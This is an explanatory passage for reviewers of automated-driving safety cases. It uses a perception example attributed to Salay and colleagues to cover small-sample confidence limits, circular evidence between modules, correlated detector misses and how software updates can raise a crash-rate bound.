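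The same example has a problem with statistical confidence. Crowded scenes account for 89% of the result, although the detector missed a smaller share of vehicles in them than in ordinary scenes, because there were only 67 crowded images, with three misses. Salay and colleagues allowed for sampling error with a normal approximation, which is unreliable with so few misses. An exact calculation at the same confidence gives an upper limit of about 15% instead of 11%, which raises the final bound almost 16-fold, to one crash in eight hours. Neither figure is a forecast for a real car, since the paper presents the example as an illustration of the method and makes several cautious assumptions. But a reviewer who finds that most of a result depends on three events should first ask for more data.

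Circular support is harder to see in a long document. To find it, the reviewer can draw an arrow from each piece of evidence to the claim it supports and look for loops. Suppose the perception tests cover only speeds below 30 km/h because the planner stays below that speed. If the planner's evidence comes from drives when perception was working, each module's evidence relies on the other module working. As with circular contracts, a loop is acceptable only if an induction over time supports it and the safety case specifies how the car recovers.

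Test labels can also make the evidence circular. If a larger version of the same detector labelled the test images, pedestrians that both networks miss are not counted as misses. People can detect this by labelling a sample of the same images by hand and checking whether the measured miss rate rises.

Wherever the argument multiplies small probabilities, the reviewer should ask for evidence that the failures are independent, or for a measured limit on how far they depend on each other. In the stopped-vehicle example, the multiplication is hidden in the formula for 14 misses out of 55. Salay and colleagues acknowledge that the formula does not suit unusual cars, which the detector may miss in every image. If the detector never recognised 1 in every 1,000 stopped vehicles, those vehicles alone would add ten times the original bound, but the miss rate per image would rise by only about 0.1 percentage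 points. Engineers can check for this by measuring how often one miss follows another. If misses are independent and occur in 6.7% of images, a miss should also be followed by another 6.7% of the time. If recordings show 60%, the misses are not independent and the calculation does not apply.

Finally, the reviewer should choose a module, suppose that the developer has replaced it, and trace the effects through the safety case. Under the 2021 template, a new detector requires only new measurements of the miss rates, provided it does not change how the car drives. The situations, error patterns and test images stay the same. But if engineers route the car away from busy roads because the new detector works badly there, the frequency of each situation changes too.

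Updates to other modules can be worse. Suppose a new version of the tracking software drops an object after five missed images instead of nine, perhaps to get rid of ghosts sooner. The detector then has to miss a stopped vehicle only ten times instead of 14 to cause a dangerous interruption in braking. With the same detector and test images, the bound rises about 64-fold. The perception team would have no reason to repeat its tests, because its own module hasn't changed. A reviewer can catch this by checking that the car runs the software version named in the evidence for every module that a number depends on.
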